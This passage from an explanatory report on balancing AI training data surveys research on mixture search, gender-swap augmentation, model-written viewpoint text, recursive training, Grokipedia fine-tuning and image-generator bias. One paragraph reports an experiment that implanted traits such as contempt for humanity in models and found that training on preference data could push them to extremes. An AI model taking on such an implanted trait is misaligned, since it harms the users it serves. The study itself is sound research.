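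Finally, a program searches for the mixture with the best predicted average. It penalizes mixtures far from the natural proportions, and it cannot repeat any group more than *k* times. If a group has *N* tokens and training uses *R*, its share can be at most *kN*/*R*. Relaxing this limit changed the mixture considerably, raising the share of pages on software development and lowering the share of literature. This suggests that literature had been included partly because there was not enough of the more useful text.

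The method works well for its purpose, which is to raise the average score on 52 benchmark tests. Models trained on the chosen mixtures matched the final performance of a model trained on natural proportions in a third as many steps. But the method doesn't favor mixtures that include more dialects or both sides of a dispute, unless that happens to improve a test score.

The choice of tests also affects the mix of subjects in the training data. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to two common benchmarks. The mixture tuned for MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, greatly increased the share of science and technology, followed by history and health. The mixture tuned for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, favoured pages on home and hobbies and on fashion and beauty. Topic shares don't measure political leaning, because a mixture can double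 the amount of political text and leave the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text unchanged.

Developers could make balance part of the search by requiring equal shares of left- and right-leaning text within each topic, just as they already limit repetition. They would first have to label the political leaning of billions of documents, which would introduce errors. They would also need a different way to check the result, because a model with 30 million parameters cannot give a coherent answer about rent control. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) reports that very small trial models are already unreliable guides to performance in mathematics and code. Developers can use such a model to test whether a mixture improves its predictions of opinion columns from each side, but they would need a much larger one to test whether the mixture changes the answers users get.

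## Can missing viewpoints be added, and does the model follow?

If a corpus has no columns arguing one side of a dispute, reweighting can't add them, so a curator has to find or generate new text. Researchers have the most experience generating text to balance gender, where a simple program can write the missing sentences.

### Swapping "he" and "she"

In counterfactual data augmentation, a program copies documents and swaps one attribute, such as gender, in the copies. It exchanges each gendered word for its partner on a list and keeps both versions:

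- Original: The engineer said he would call his wife.
- Copy: The engineer said she would call her husband.

Suppose a corpus has 90 sentences about male engineers and 10 about female ones. Swapping the gender in every sentence and adding the copies gives 90 more about women and 10 more about men, so each gender ends up with 100. This corrects the association between gender and occupation, but only by making the shares equal, whatever the starting numbers. A curator who wanted 20% of the engineers to be women, to match employment statistics, would add swapped copies of only 12 or 13 of the sentences about men.

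The copies also make the corpus longer and more repetitive, so any change in the model might come from the repetition. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) separated the two effects. BabyLMs are small models that learn from about 100 million words, roughly as many as a child may have encountered by the age of 13. The one in this experiment resembled BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words and does not hold conversations. Training it took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, so the team could retrain it from scratch for each change to the corpus.

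Male words made up 2.07% of the original corpus and female words 1.03%. The team added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, which enlarged the corpus by about 59%. For comparison, it trained another model on a corpus in which the same number of randomly chosen sentences were duplicated. It measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite, which an unbiased model would do half the time.

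The flipped copies clearly reduced the bias, while the random duplicates reduced it only a little. Both models lost some linguistic ability, although the one trained with flipped copies nearly caught up after longer training. The flipped copies had similar effects across runs with different random starting points. The reduction in bias therefore came mostly from the swap, while the loss of linguistic ability probably came from the repetition (see "How are existing documents reweighted?"). Tests of this kind are only loosely related to how a model treats people in use, and the harder tests that would measure this don't work on a model this small.

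Plain swapping makes mistakes because it ignores context. "Her" should become "his" in some sentences and "him" in others. "She was the first woman on the council" becomes "He was the first man on the council", which is grammatical but probably false. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, argue that such sentences differ too much from ordinary text and that training on them makes a model worse at language.

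To fix this, the team had a larger model, Llama 3 8B, rewrite each swapped sentence with more context. The model being corrected then helped select which rewritten sentences to keep. For each one, the program generated several versions, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how widely the probability was spread across the meanings. A wide spread suggests the sentence is ambiguous or hard for the model to interpret. The team discarded the 30% of sentences with the widest spread and trained the model on the rest.

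In the results below, the language score is the percentage of cases where a model picks a meaningful sentence over a meaningless one. The stereotype score is the percentage where it picks the stereotype, so 50 is ideal.

| Model | Training | Language score | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None added | 79.87 | 59.95 |
| BERT | Plain swaps | 68.41 | 58.55 |
| BERT | Swaps with context | 78.67 | 57.75 |
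| GPT-2 | None added | 77.46 | 63.17 |
| GPT-2 | Plain swaps | 69.61 | 57.34 |
| GPT-2 | Swaps with context | 75.25 | 56.13 |

Plain swaps lowered BERT's language ability by more than 11 points, and the added context restored about 10 of them. The added context improved the stereotype score by only about one point in either model, so it is mainly useful for repairing the damage from plain swaps. Training the same models on rewritten sentences without any swaps would show how much of the remaining gain comes from the swaps.

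### Why opinions cannot be swapped

Gendered words come in pairs, and a sentence usually still makes sense after a program swaps them, but the same method does not work for arguments. One argument might be "A higher income tax discourages people from working, so Parliament should reject it." If a program changes only "reject" to "pass", the premise no longer supports the conclusion. If it also changes "discourages" to "encourages", the argument is consistent, but few supporters of the tax would rely on it. They would be more likely to start with the hospitals that the tax could pay for, and then answer the point about work. Adding their viewpoint requires a different argument with its own evidence, which a list of paired words cannot supply.

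An argument's conclusion doesn't reveal which side it comes from. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who oppose a tax increase. The one on the left objects to the burden on workers, and the one on the right objects to the reach of the state. A corpus could contain plenty of opposition to the tax and still lack one of these arguments. Filling that gap requires text that makes the missing argument.

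A program could swap the names of parties instead, but that would change the facts. Swapping "Democrat" and "Republican" throughout a history of American health care would credit the Republicans with Barack Obama's reforms. Training data that included both versions would be balanced but inaccurate, because it would show each party supporting and opposing the same laws equally often.

### Licensing and commissioning

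The safest way to add a missing viewpoint is to use text written by people who hold it. Developers can license such text, for instance by paying for a magazine's paywalled archive. Newspapers run by exiles could supply some of the criticism that censors have deleted at home. Licensed text contains arguments that people made for their own reasons and in their own words. However, licensing requires a publisher with an archive to sell, which excludes groups such as tenants who post on forums. Even where archives exist, they represent some people better than others. Licensing conservative magazines would add the views of professional conservative writers, but much less from conservatives who never write for magazines.

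A curator can commission writing to fill a particular gap. In the previous section's invented example, the curator had only 20 right-leaning answers on gay and transgender rights and had to discard most of the 1,600 left-leaning ones. Paying writers for 80 more right-leaning answers would be a small job, and using each of the resulting 100 answers 16 times would match all 1,600. But a few people writing to a brief may produce what they think the client wants, and their habits of style would appear in every repeat.

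Pretraining needs far more text. In the political audit described earlier, the sample of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus contained about 7,900 more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, a gap equal to 1.7% of the sample. If the same share holds across the corpus's 3.15 billion web documents, closing the gap with new text alone would take more than 50 million right-leaning documents. No developer could commission that many from people, so commissioned writing is practical only for post-training data and a few neglected topics. Anyone who wants to add viewpoints at pretraining scale will be tempted to have a model write the documents.

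### Letting a model write the missing text

Current models can argue for almost any position on request. Elbouanani and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write three arguments for and three against each of 62 political propositions, from each of five positions between the radical left and the radical right, for a total of 1,860 arguments. Human annotators read 100 of them and identified the intended political position of 92 and the intended side of 96.

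This tests whether the arguments are recognisable, but a caricature of a conservative is also recognisable as one, perhaps more so than a real conservative. A curator would learn more by asking people who hold a view whether the text expresses it as they would.

Models also seem to respond differently to generated arguments than to real ones. The same study replayed debates between people on Debate.org and compared them with conversations between a model and a simulated user. By the fifth turn, models had accepted the argument of 39.0% of the real left-wing debaters and 81.9% of the simulated ones. For right-wing debaters, the figures were 15.5% and 37.4%. The comparison is rough, because the simulated users kept pressing the model while the real debaters had been addressing another person, but it is a reason not to treat generated opinions as a fair sample of human ones.

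A model can bring its own outlook into text even when it isn't told to argue for anything. Trhlik and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the toxic sentences in their small corpus while keeping the meaning. Training a model on the rewritten corpus barely reduced its bias, whereas deleting the toxic sentences reduced it significantly. They suspect that the rewriting replaced some of the original bias with Llama's own. Similarly, a left-leaning model could write a right-leaning column that ends with the required conclusion but relies on the model's usual assumptions everywhere else.

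### Does the leaning grow with each round?

Model-written text ends up online, where crawlers collect it for the next model. This feedback loop could pass on a leaning unchanged or strengthen it. Repeated training on generated text can also lead to model collapse, in which models gradually lose rare material and their output becomes less varied.

Rare opinions are vulnerable for a simple reason. If a view appears in a share *p* of the documents that a model writes, the chance that a sample of *n* documents leaves it out completely is

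(1 − *p*)^*n*.

A view that appears in 0.1% of documents has about a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of 1,000. If the next model learns only from that sample, it may have no examples of the view, and in that case its output is unlikely to include it. Adding new human text in each round prevents this, provided people who hold the view are still writing and the crawler reaches them.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether training a model on its own text amplifies associations between gender and occupation. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers for each of 28 occupations. The model then wrote new biographies and trained on them for five rounds. In one version it continued the first 30 tokens of real biographies, and in another it wrote whole biographies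 after seeing three examples. They also ran both versions with a restart, in which each round's text trained an earlier copy of the model, so only the text carried over.

After each round, the model had to pick the right occupation for a real biography from two similar ones, such as nurse and physician. For each occupation, the team took the difference between the model's success rates for men and for women, then averaged the squares of these differences. A score of zero would mean equal success rates for men and women in every occupation. The score was 13.18 before any synthetic training.

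| Method | Highest gap | Gap after five rounds | General knowledge after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues real openings | 20.37 | 19.38 | 32.08% |
| Writes from examples | 18.82 | 13.45 | 24.63% |
| Continues real openings, with restarts | 18.34 | 17.92 | 39.14% |
| Writes from examples, with restarts | 19.66 | 18.90 | 37.31% |

General knowledge here means accuracy on MMLU, a test with four options per question, on which the model scored 42.14% at the start. In the second row, the gap almost returned to its original size, but the model was scoring no better than random guessing, so the change reflects a general loss of ability more than a correction of its bias.

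Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias rises before other damage becomes visible. The first round supports this, since the gap in the top row rose to 15.84 while the MMLU score hardly moved. But by the time the gap peaked in round four, the MMLU score had fallen by more than eight points. The gap also jumped by more than four points between some consecutive rounds, so a rise of five or six points in one small model is only suggestive.

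Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found little amplification in a larger set of experiments, reported in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models a trait, such as contempt for humanity or pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and then trained each generation on text from the one before. Another model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100. The trait grew by at least 15 points in only 12 of 270 runs with synthetic documents. It more often stayed level or faded. Where it did grow, the models usually became less coherent, and small changes in the amount of data could make the trait fade instead of grow.

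The exception was training on preference data. When the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's, traits often grew to an extreme. This mostly stopped when they started each generation again from the original model. A company that keeps updating one assistant on user feedback is closer to training the same model continuously than to restarting from the original each time.

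The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Roe and colleagues implanted unusual traits and counted only large increases, while Proskurina and colleagues studied a common stereotype that the model already had. Neither paper measured political leaning, although Roe and colleagues mention earlier work in which political bias grew over successive generations of GPT-2. Whether a bias grows or only persists may not matter much to a curator, because synthetic text that keeps the leaning of the model that wrote it cannot correct that leaning.

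Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) studied political leaning itself in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*. They started with five mixtures of tweets by US senators, ranging from entirely right-leaning to entirely left-leaning. In each of 20 generations, they trained a fresh model of 1 to 2 billion parameters on tweets from a shared pool, then added the model's tweets and some new human ones to the pool. They used Llama 3.3 70B to rate the leaning of the resulting tweets.

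The outcome depended on the starting mixture. Strong leanings in either direction became weaker, a moderate left leaning became stronger, and a moderate right leaning turned into a left one. The share of neutral tweets tended to rise and the share of the most partisan ones to fall, while the share of moderately partisan tweets hardly changed. If the rater leaned left, it may have misplaced the midpoint, which would make it harder to tell when a leaning had reversed. This problem affects the finding about strongly partisan tweets less. Their decline suggests that a curator who asks models to supply a missing viewpoint will tend to get a milder version of it, and an even milder one if later models are trained on the result.

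In the same study, quality and variety depended heavily on the proportion of synthetic text. On one set of tweets, they barely fell when a sixteenth of each generation's new text was synthetic. The losses grew with the synthetic share and levelled off once that share reached about half. The first section gave an estimate that about 24% of recently crawled pages contain text that a model wrote or revised, which falls between those points. But the comparison is loose, because those pages come from many models and people edited some of them.

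### Grokipedia

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, has proposed the most ambitious use of synthetic text. In June 2025 its founder, Elon Musk, announced that Grok would rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors, and that xAI would then retrain the model on the result. In October 2025 the company launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes, partly by adapting articles from Wikipedia.

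Having a model rewrite the training text could help with matters of fact, because a model that can check sources could correct a wrong date in thousands of places. But correcting errors won't settle a dispute about rent control. To rewrite a page on that subject, the model has to decide again which arguments come first and which sources deserve trust. When people write the pages, thousands of them make these decisions differently. If one model rewrites everything, any leaning it has will affect every subject, and the next model will learn from text with less disagreement in it.

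The rewriting appears to change the text's politics. A 2026 comparison by Mohammadi and Yasseri, cited by Elbouanani and colleagues, found that Grokipedia's political content and choice of sources are to the right of Wikipedia's. Outsiders cannot tell how much rewritten text Grok has been trained on, but they can train other models on Grokipedia and observe the effect.

### Early experiments with partisan text

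Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) made the first well-known attempt to change a model's politics through its training text, in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They collected left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from both news outlets and the discussion site Reddit, which gave them six corpora of similar size. They continued pretraining two much older models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a relative of BERT), separately on each corpus. They then tested the resulting models with the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that scores social and economic views from −10 to 10.

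The models generally moved toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest shift was in RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text moved it by 0.64. Training for longer, or on more partisan text, did not push the scores to the extremes.

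Because RoBERTa cannot write out an answer, the researchers gave it each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "disagree" in the blank. A score based on one blank is a weak measure of political leaning, so they also used the retrained models to detect hate speech and misinformation. The models trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting hate speech against Black and gay people, while those trained on right-leaning text tended to be better at detecting it against white people and men. The differences were mostly a few percentage points, but they show that the added text affected more than the questionnaire answers.

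Feng and colleagues doubted that filtering or augmentation would suit political text in practice, because both risk censoring people or excluding them from political life. As one alternative, they kept the partisan models separate and combined their judgements, which raised accuracy at detecting misinformation from 88.8% for the original RoBERTa to 90.9%. Combining several models often improves accuracy whatever their politics, so a fairer comparison would have been with several copies of RoBERTa trained on the same mixed text. This method also suits a detector, which gives a yes or no, better than an assistant, which has to write one answer.

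### Wikipedia against Grokipedia

Elbouanani and colleagues repeated this kind of test with modern assistants and a much better control. They found 52,304 political articles, including biographies of politicians, that exist in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the Wikipedia versions and another on the Grokipedia versions, then did the same with the larger Qwen3-32B. Each pair used the same subjects, settings and number of training passes, so the main difference was how the two encyclopedias covered the same people and events.

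Each model then debated the 62 statements of the Political Compass. It first gave its own view, and then a simulated user with an assigned political position argued with it for five turns. Other language models judged whether the model's final reply accepted the user's argument, and their verdicts closely matched human annotators' verdicts on a sample of replies.

Users from every political position argued for both the progressive and the conservative side of each statement. This matters because a model that simply agrees with progressive conclusions would otherwise seem to favour left-wing users, who usually argue for them. The researchers also adjusted for how far the model's initial view was from the user's, and for the user's apparent expertise and style. The gap that remains is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the model accepted arguments from left-wing and from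 right-wing users:

| Model | Before training | After Wikipedia | After Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +16.2 | +13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +14.3 | +8.6 | +0.1 |

The last two columns compare two separately trained copies of each model, not one model before and after training. Training on Wikipedia also narrowed the gap, especially in the larger model, so part of the change may come from extra training on any encyclopedia. The difference between the two copies better measures the effect of Grokipedia's text in particular, and it is 14.4 points for the smaller model and 8.5 for the larger. Both differences are far larger than chance variation between the debate questions would explain.

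The small negative figure for Qwen3-8B has a confidence interval of −3.5 to +1.0, so it does not establish that the model came to favour the right. The left-right gap covers only two of the five positions, and it can be near zero even when a new imbalance has appeared at the extremes. After the Grokipedia training, this model was relatively most receptive to users on the radical right, whom it had previously resisted.

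Training on encyclopedia articles changed how the models behaved in conversation, which also suggests that leaning can carry over from one kind of text to another. Kovač and colleagues found little such transfer for quality and variety in the recursive experiments described above. For example, properties of the human tweets rarely predicted what happened to the Wikipedia paragraphs that the same model wrote.

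The experiment does not show which differences between Grokipedia and Wikipedia moved the models, since the articles differ in authorship and style as well as politics. A third copy of the model, trained on Wikipedia articles rewritten by a less partisan model, would help separate these causes. Each version also appears to come from a single training run, so the confidence intervals reflect variation between debate questions, not between runs.

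The encyclopedia experiment also used fine-tuning rather than pretraining. The models learned from 165 to 172 million tokens of encyclopedia text at the end of their training. In a pretraining corpus of six trillion tokens, the same articles would make up about 0.003%, scattered among everything else. The experiment that added Chinese state media to Llama 2 has the same limitation (see "How does state-controlled media enter training data?"). Both experiments show that a model follows concentrated text added late in training. They don't show how much of a missing viewpoint a curator would have to add at the start of training, or whether the effect would survive post-training, when preference data from varied raters could push the answers in other directions (see "Does later training undo what the corpus taught?").

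A model that is equally receptive to left-wing and right-wing users can still be slanted in other ways, such as by favoring arguments for progressive conclusions. Across the four untouched models in the main study, such arguments were 29.4 points more likely to succeed than arguments for conservative conclusions, after the same adjustments. That is about twice the gap between left-wing and right-wing users.

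Equal receptiveness is also different from accuracy. A model would have no gap if it accepted two in five arguments from everyone, regardless of the evidence. But if users on one side argued badly, a model that accepted only sound arguments could have a large gap.

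## Does balancing work for image generators?

Image generators such as DALL-E and Stable Diffusion learn from captioned pictures. Their biases are easier to measure than a political leaning, since anyone can ask for a hundred pictures of an engineer and count how many show women.

### How captions teach a model who does what

Much of the public evidence comes from datasets by LAION, a German nonprofit. Its LAION-400M dataset pairs about 400 million images from Common Crawl with their alt text, the short description that a web page attaches to an image.

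The generators discussed here are mostly diffusion models. In training, a program adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to remove the noise using the caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, often 20 to 50, guided by the user's prompt. If most of the training pictures captioned "engineer" showed men, the model will tend to produce a man when the prompt asks for an engineer.

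People caption images of men and women differently. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of 62 occupations with its training images. When prompts did not mention gender, women made up 10% of the engineers the model drew. They were also 10% of the engineers in training images whose captions did not mention gender, so the model had reproduced the part of its data that resembled the prompts. It seemed to exaggerate the imbalance only when compared with all the training images, in which women made up 25% of the engineers.

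The study measured exaggeration as |*g* − 50| − |*t* − 50|, where *g* and *t* are the percentages of women in the generated and training images. The average over all occupations was 12.57 percentage points. It fell to 4.35 when the researchers used only training images whose captions left out gender and were worded much like the prompts.

Balancing is harder when captions mention gender more often for one group than for the other. Captions mentioned gender for 68% of the female mechanics and only 30% of the male ones. If a curator evened out the numbers but left the captions alone, then for every 100 mechanics of each gender, 32 women and 70 men would have captions without gender. Women would then be 31% of the pictures from which the model learns what "mechanic" means when no gender is given. To get equal numbers of women and men from the prompt "mechanic", the curator would have to balance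 those pictures separately or rewrite the captions.

Image generators trained without captions produce attributes about as often as they appear in the training data. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained such models on photographs of celebrities and of clothes, then compared how often attributes appeared in the training data and in the generated images. The frequency of clear-cut attributes shifted by less than one percentage point on average. Attributes that lie on a spectrum shifted by 3 to 5 points, partly because many pictures fall near the labelling program's cut-off, where a slight change flips the label.

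### How OpenAI repaired its own filter

In 2022, while preparing DALL-E 2, OpenAI wanted to remove violent and sexual pictures from hundreds of millions of training images. Its staff defined each category, collected a few hundred examples and counterexamples, and trained classifiers on them. They then repeatedly selected images that were difficult for the classifiers and had people label them. OpenAI set the thresholds to catch nearly all objectionable images, accepting many false alarms. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't break any rules.

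To check the effect, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier generator, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on the full data generated more men than women, while the one trained on the filtered data generated almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the web shows women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers themselves might be biased against pictures of women.

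The filters looked only at the images, so the captions offered a quick way to check what they had removed. Filtering cut the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would have dropped from 50% to about 48% of their combined mentions, which seems too little to explain the change in the generated CEOs. The filters may have removed far more women from some kinds of picture than from others. The size of the change is also uncertain, because OpenAI published no counts of the generated CEOs.

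OpenAI explained its remedy with cats and dogs. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Dogs are then a third of what remains, and doubling the loss on every dog picture restores the balance. In a real dataset nobody has a list of the groups that a filter has thinned out, so OpenAI trained another classifier to find them:

1. It drew equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and the filtered datasets.
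2. It trained the classifier to estimate the probability *p* that an image came from the unfiltered one.
3. It gave each image in the filtered dataset the weight *p*/(1 − *p*), so an image with *p* = 0.8 counts four times.

In the example, dogs are 1/2 of the unfiltered data and 1/3 of the filtered data. For a dog, *p* is (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3), or 0.6, and the weight is 1.5. For a cat, *p* is 3/7 and the weight is 0.75. A dog therefore counts twice as much as a cat, which makes up for the filtered data having half as many dogs as cats.

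OpenAI also had to use a fairly crude classifier that picked up broad categories. A perfect one would learn exactly which images the filter removes, so it would give all the surviving images the same weight, and the imbalance would remain.

The new weights brought the frequencies of "man" and "woman" to within about 1% of their original values, and a model retrained with them behaved much more like the unfiltered one. OpenAI was only trying to restore the unfiltered model's behaviour, so the weights did not correct its tendency to draw more men than women as CEOs. Filtering also remained a problem, since OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* again mentioned sexualised images of women and possible bias in the filter.

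### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

OpenAI's keyword counts only roughly indicated who was in the pictures. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people directly. A detection program drew boxes around everyone it found, and the team discarded boxes too small to judge, which left about 200 million people in 108 million images. Three models that can interpret pictures then labelled a sample by apparent gender and race. The team trained classifiers to label the rest, using mainly the labels on which the three models agreed.

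About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women, with the others unclear or mixed. In a check of 648 images, the classifier and human annotators never confused men with women, though they sometimes disagreed about whether a person's gender was visible. The race labels are much less reliable. More than half the boxes had no clear race label, and the human annotators agreed with each other barely more often than they agreed with the classifier.

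The associations were more skewed than the numbers of people in each group. Among images whose captions contained one of 63 crime-related words, the share of men was 57% higher than in the dataset as a whole. The share of people who looked Middle Eastern was about three times as high as expected, and the share of people who looked Black was 51% higher.

The team then tested how well such patterns predict a model's behaviour. For each of more than 2,000 words for roles and occupations, it calculated the share of women in the matching training images, leaving out images that showed both genders. It compared this with the share of women in up to 100 images that Stable Diffusion generated for the same word. The correlation was 0.80, so a straight line accounts for 64% of the variation between words. For CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, a straight line accounts for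 57% to 71% of the variation, depending on the test images. With so many words, chance is a much less plausible explanation than it was for the eight policies in the political audit.

As with that audit, a high correlation does not show that the model's imbalances are as large as the data's, or that balancing the data would remove two-thirds of them. The uneven captions of men and women may explain some of the remaining third, since Girrbach and colleagues counted both captions that mention gender and captions that do not. They could not draw a conclusion about race because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white.

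### Balancing a billion captioned images

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of data balancing by training more than 150 CLIP-type models, most of them on a billion captioned images. These models do not generate images, but Stable Diffusion uses part of CLIP to interpret its prompts, so CLIP's associations could affect the images it produces.

The study separated two of the kinds of bias described in the first section. In its terms, representation bias means that a group's share of the data is off target, and association bias means that a label such as "pilot" goes with one group more than with others.

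An algorithm gave each image a probability of being kept, chosen so that the genders met their targets and no occupation was correlated with gender. This removed about 10% of the data. Because a model might still link pilots to men through cockpits and other machinery, the researchers also made a version of the dataset that removed the correlation between gender and a list of such proxies, including "computer" and "briefcase".

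The test for representation bias in the finished model was whether it matched ordinary pictures to "man" more readily than to "woman". Balancing reduced this bias, and the data used last in training had the most effect. A model trained on balanced data for only the final 10% of training ended up with about as little bias as one trained on it throughout. Switching back to the original data for the last 10% undid most of the benefit.

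Stereotyped associations, by contrast, weakened gradually with the amount of training on balanced data, whether that data came first or last. A developer can therefore fix a general preference for men late and with little training, but has to balance the data from the start to substantially weaken the link between men and pilots. The list of stand-ins improved representation but made associations slightly worse, probably because the algorithm could not meet so many conditions at once.

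The researchers also tested a newer type of model by showing it a photograph of a man and one of a woman and asking which was, for example, the nurse. For each occupation, they measured how much more often the model chose one gender than the other, and they reported the largest gap. Training on balanced data from the start reduced that gap from 38.8 to 29.9 points on one set of photographs, from 38.2 to 33.7 on another and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a third. At least 70% of the gap remained on every set.

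Balancing had a mixed effect on quality. It removed many pictures of people. This made the first models better at classifying objects but worse at matching captions to photographs, many of which show people. When the team also filtered out badly captioned images and used the newer type of model, balancing slightly improved both skills.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 public models of this family. In one test, the models had to identify a celebrity's hair colour, which is correlated with gender. In another, they had to identify the type of car in a picture where both the background and a nearby object could mislead them. The researchers scored each model by its accuracy on the group it handled worst. On the car test, size made no difference, but models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged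 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size.

That result is evidence that better data helps, but not that demographic balancing in particular does, because the filter selected images by how well they matched their captions. The two averages also come from different sets of models, so filtering may not explain the whole gap.

Other recent work corrects the finished model instead of its data. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) takes this approach because rebalancing requires access to the data or the model's parameters, and often expensive retraining. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) found no systematic advantage for correction methods that use demographic labels. The ones that had learned from face photographs did badly on whole scenes.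 The same problem may limit the use of datasets such as *IndicFairFace* (2026), which has 7,200 face photographs balanced by gender and Indian state.

### Features that stand in for gender

A dataset can have equal numbers of men and women in every job and still teach a model to treat them differently. In this invented dataset, each job has 100 men and 100 women:

| | In an operating theatre | Posing in an office | Total |
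|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctors | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Female doctors | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Male nurses | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Female nurses | 30 | 70 | 100 |

A generator that reproduces these shares will draw women half the time for "a doctor", so it will pass any test that only counts women. For "a doctor in an operating theatre", only 20% of its pictures will show women, and for "a woman doctor", most will show someone posing in an office. Setting still predicts gender, since guessing "man" for every theatre and "woman" for every office would be right for 300 of the 400 people.

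Real generators show this kind of difference. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) prompted four of them for "a man" and "a woman" working in each of 20 occupations, starting each pair from the same random noise. All four tended to show the men doing the job and the women idle, posing or framed as in a portrait. One of them, PixArt-Σ, showed the man working in 18 of the 20 occupations. The women also looked younger than the men in 79 of the 80 combinations of generator and occupation.

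The difference in posture appeared only when the prompt named an occupation, and it was generally larger in occupations where women are rare. Because the prompts fixed the share of women at exactly half, counting women would not have revealed this difference. The study did not examine the generators' training data, so it does not show whether the poses come from photographs like those in the table. It found that the models set a picture's layout in the first 10% to 20% of the steps. Averaging the predictions for "man" and "woman" during some of the early steps, then switching to the requested gender, removed 58% to 72% of the occupation-specific difference but was less effective for age.

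In the invented dataset, a curator could also balance each setting by giving each image of a female doctor in a theatre four times the weight of each image of a male one. But clothing, lighting or distance from the camera might still predict gender. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 combinations for each gender in each job, far more than the 100 images in each row of the table.

Balancing features one at a time is not enough. Suppose half the male doctors have both a white coat and a stethoscope and the other half have neither, while half the female doctors have only the coat and the other half only the stethoscope. Each item appears on half of the men and half of the women, but the two together still reveal every doctor's gender.

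Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, tried to avoid the problem with an image version of counterfactual data augmentation. They erased the person from each photograph and used a generator to paint in a man in one copy and a woman in another, keeping the surroundings the same. Generators tend to add other differences between the genders, such as brighter clothes for women, so the team made 30 versions for each gender and kept the one from each set that best matched the prompt and the original objects and colours.

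They then trained models to name the objects in photographs. The table below shows the results for one of these models. Accuracy is a standard score out of 100, and leakage is how much more the model's answers reveal about a person's gender than the correct answers do. For the last column, they hid the people in the photographs and had a model guess their gender from the surroundings. The ratio is the number of guesses for the more common gender divided by the number for the other, so 1 is ideal.

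| Training data | Accuracy | Leakage | Ratio of guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Repeating images from the smaller groups | 62.6 | 9.7 | 3.8 |
| Dropping images from the larger groups | 58.3 | 12.2 | 2.0 |
| Original plus repainted images | 66.9 | 8.1 | 4.6 |
| Repainted images only | 66.0 | 7.5 | 1.1 |

Repeating and dropping images both reduced bias, but they also reduced accuracy. Using the repainted images resulted in less bias and higher accuracy than either method, but only when they completely replaced the originals. These results come from models that recognise images. A generator trained on repainted people would also learn to imitate the repainting, including any flaws the filters missed.

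### When is balancing enough?

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, worked out conditions under which balancing does succeed. They studied classifiers, which predict a label (such as blond hair) from a picture while some other factor (such as gender) is correlated with that label. Balancing makes the label and the factor independent. It is enough if two things are true of the original data:

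- The parts of the picture that properly indicate the label look the same for both genders, once the label is known. Blond hair has to look alike on men and women.
- Everything else in the picture is related to the label only through gender. Among women, for instance, make-up must not be more common on blondes.

Another condition is that the trained model has learned to rely on the right parts of the picture. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so balancing may sometimes work without them.

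The team tested this on handwritten digits. Models had to decide whether a digit was small or large while a coloured band at the top gave a misleading hint. Balancing the data by band colour raised accuracy in the worst group from 38% to 84%. When the researchers added a green cross as a second hint and again balanced only the band, accuracy in the worst group was 56%. When the band's colour depended on the digit and the hidden factor together, accuracy in the worst group was zero, even after balancing.

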